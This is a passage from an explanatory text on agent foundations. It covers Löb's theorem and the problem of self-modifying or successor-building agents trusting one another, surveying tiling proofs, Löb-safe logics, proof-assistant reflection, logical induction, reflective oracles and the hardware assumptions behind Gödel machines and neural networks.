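The argument relies on PA being sound. The people who start X have to believe this, but X doesn't have to prove it. The drawback is that X itself can't prove that it is safe. The method also needs a goal that an agent can fail at a definite step. The button example doesn't have one, because someone could still press the button later, however long the agents have waited.

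In *Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 post, the agent proves that a safety proof will exist for whatever its successor does, instead of proving directly that the successor is safe. This requires only line 1 of the earlier argument, not line 2. An outside observer who believes PA is sound can then conclude that the successor is safe.

The agent doesn't reach that conclusion, so an unsound theory can cause it to make serious mistakes. If it used PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", it could prove that PA proves every sentence, and would accept any successor. According to the post, the method will probably be brittle.

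#### Löb-safe logics

The obstacle also affects logics of knowledge and belief, where the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024), such a logic needs self-referring sentences and the counterparts of D1, D2 and D3 to prove Löb's theorem. The counterpart of D3 is introspection, which means that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it.

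The usual logic of knowledge, S5, has D1, D2 and an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Introspection follows from its other axioms. If we add self-reference, then Löb's theorem and the truth axiom imply that the agent knows every sentence, including 0 = 1.

The usual logic of belief, KD45, allows false beliefs but rules out contradictory ones. Even ruling out contradictory beliefs is too strong a requirement. From "I don't believe 0 = 1", it follows that "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". The agent believes this conditional by D1, so by Löb's theorem it believes 0 = 1.

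Ahrenbach proposes two logics with relaxed axioms, Reasonable and Supported Löb-Safe Epistemic Doxastic logic ("doxastic" means "about belief"). He wants to keep self-reference because people can reason about self-referring sentences. He treats D1 and D2 as standard, and leaves a logic without the truth axiom to future work because it would go against the history of Western philosophy. The only axiom left to give up for knowledge is introspection. Without it, the agent could know an action is safe without knowing that it knows this.

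An agent with the full diagonal lemma runs into a contradiction even if it gives up introspection. The lemma provides a sentence G equivalent to "the agent knows that G is false". If G were true, the agent would know that G is false, and since whatever the agent knows is true, G would be false. So G is false. We have just proved this, so by D1 the agent knows it. But then G is true, which is a contradiction. The argument, a version of one that Richard Montague published in 1963, uses D1 and the truth axiom but neither D2 nor D3. A logic with unrestricted self-reference therefore has to weaken either D1 or the truth axiom.

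### What proof assistants have checked

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, to implement a form of trust. Their principle is "if S is provable, then S". To get it, they assumed that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't guarantee it exists. This let them build a model of HOL4's logic inside HOL4 and ensure that S means the same in the model as outside it. If the logic proves S, then S is true in the model, so S also holds outside it.

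This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because "provable" refers to the logic without the extra assumption. It corresponds to one step in the chain, where a stronger theory implies that whatever a weaker one proves is true. Fallenstein and Kumar also assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to support model polymorphism, a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves.

HOL4 checked the reasoning behind the trust principle, but this doesn't determine which actions an agent should call safe. Kumar points out in an interview, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), that "safe" has meaning only relative to the values of a system's users. The formula for safe(b) therefore has to come from people. The Agda proofs of Löb's theorem and the Lean work by Duclaux and colleagues don't cover self-replacement.

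### Using probability instead of proof

An agent that acts on probabilities doesn't need a proof that its successor is always right. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't choose to modify the other when given the chance.

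The agents choose the action or plan with the highest expected utility. In the simplest theorem, an agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. For each plan that includes a self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without one. For example, a robot could pretend to use a soldering iron on its circuits and then act as the new circuits would have made it act. If only behaviour affects the payoff, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

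Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that makes only one decision has no later decision to trust. A realistic agent has to do new work at each step. But an agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets which one it chose, and chooses again, knowing this is the second time. It gets 10 dollars for green both times, 5 dollars for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably chose red the first time, it will choose red again.

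The proof that this agent doesn't prefer to modify itself assumes that no such traps exist, which the researchers call a bold and unjustifiable assumption. A more detailed version assumes that the agent expects at least as much utility from its later action being the best one as from any particular later action it could fix now. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens when this is only approximately true. An error of 0.1 in the expected utility adds at most 0.1 to the gain the agent could see in modifying itself. Unless the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, the agent could still see a gain in modifying itself.

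#### Logical induction

These theorems assume that the agent has probabilities, including for statements about its own choices. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. It treats each probability as a price between 0 and 1 and revises the prices daily as it finds proofs. The prices must not let any trader with an efficient strategy make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the prices ignored a pattern that an efficient program could find, a trader could exploit that pattern.

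Although PA can't prove its own consistency, the probability that a logical inductor based on PA assigns on day n to "PA has no contradiction within n symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. In the long run, if the inductor conditions on its probability for S being above 0.9 at some later date, it also assigns S a probability of about 0.9 or more. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this approximate version of "if S is provable, then S".

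The method doesn't solve the problem of choosing an action. The Troll Bridge argument applies to an agent that assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves, and the probability a logical inductor assigns to each theorem approaches 1. An agent that is almost certain it won't take an action also has little evidence about what would happen if it did.

#### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described in 2015, deal with programs that try to predict each other. Such an oracle answers questions of the form "does this program return 1 with probability above p?", where the program may consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

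This exception allows the oracle to handle a program designed to contradict it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 with probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer. But if it answers "yes" half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and the exception allows a random answer in that case.

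Reflective oracles therefore remove the endless regress that Howard noticed in programs that simulate each other. They aren't computable in general, so a real machine can only approximate them. They also don't reproduce the cooperation between FairBots. If each player uses the oracle to predict the other and then chooses its best reply, both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to any prediction.

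### What has to be true of the hardware

A Gödel machine's axioms are true only if the machine works as they state. In the design, the environment can affect the machine only through its inputs, and the hardware never makes a mistake.

A single fault can make the machine's theory inconsistent, because the machine accepts observations as theorems. Suppose the axioms imply that a stored bit is 0, but a cosmic ray changes it to 1. If the machine reads the bit, it adds the theorem that the bit is 1. The theory then contains a contradiction and proves every sentence, including the target theorem for any rewrite, so the machine could replace itself with anything.

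To prevent this, the hardware axioms could give each operation a small probability of failure. The changed bit would then be unlikely, but it would no longer contradict the axioms. This helps the machine reason about faults, but the program that checks its proofs still runs on the same hardware. Demski and colleagues similarly assume that the hardware runs the software faithfully and that every self-modification works as intended.

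The axioms also have to cover every source of randomness. Schmidhuber's machine relies on the assumption that its inputs follow some distribution in a given set. If the true distribution isn't in the set, a rewrite may lower the expected reward despite a valid proof that it increases it.

Other people may also edit the program. If the environment can modify the agent, as in Orseau and Ring's work, the environment axioms would have to describe everyone and everything able to change the agent's memory. Schmidhuber's hardware axioms leave this out.

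Finally, the machine needs a description of itself that it can use. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that a fully detailed model of the agent would be as big as the whole agent, so it can't fit inside the agent's head. The recursion theorem gives a program access to its own text, but not a short way to work out what that text will do. For that, the program needs general proofs, which are practical only if it has a structure that the proofs can use.

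#### Learned networks

A neural network consists of many adjustable numbers, called weights, and fixed instructions for combining them with an input. A Run formula exists for it because the weights are a finite list and the instructions are ordinary arithmetic, but every assumption above is harder to meet for a neural network.

Size is the most obvious problem. A network with 100 billion weights that uses each weight once does about 200 billion additions and multiplications for a single step of output. At 100 symbols per operation, a proof of what the network does in one step would take about 20 trillion symbols and cover only one input. For D, the program that subtracts 2, induction gave one short proof that covers every input. No comparable method is known for the weights that training produces.

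We could give the network a shorter name, such as "the result of this training program on this data". But to prove much about the network from that name, we would have to work through the whole training run in the theory. The network also doesn't contain a quine, so it would have to read its weights from a file.

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (10,000 − 10,000) + 1 as 1, but 10,000 + (−10,000 + 1) as 0, because it rounds −9,999 to −10,000. When many processors add numbers in parallel, the order can vary from run to run, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input. The step formula has to specify the order or treat it as random.

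Demski and colleagues think future AI systems may gain access to their own weights and modify them, but they write that their theorems are still far from offering much practical advice. A system often knows even less about another network. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a deployed model that others can question without seeing its weights. They therefore extend their theory to programs that receive a probability distribution over their opponent's possible programs instead of the opponent's code. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other.
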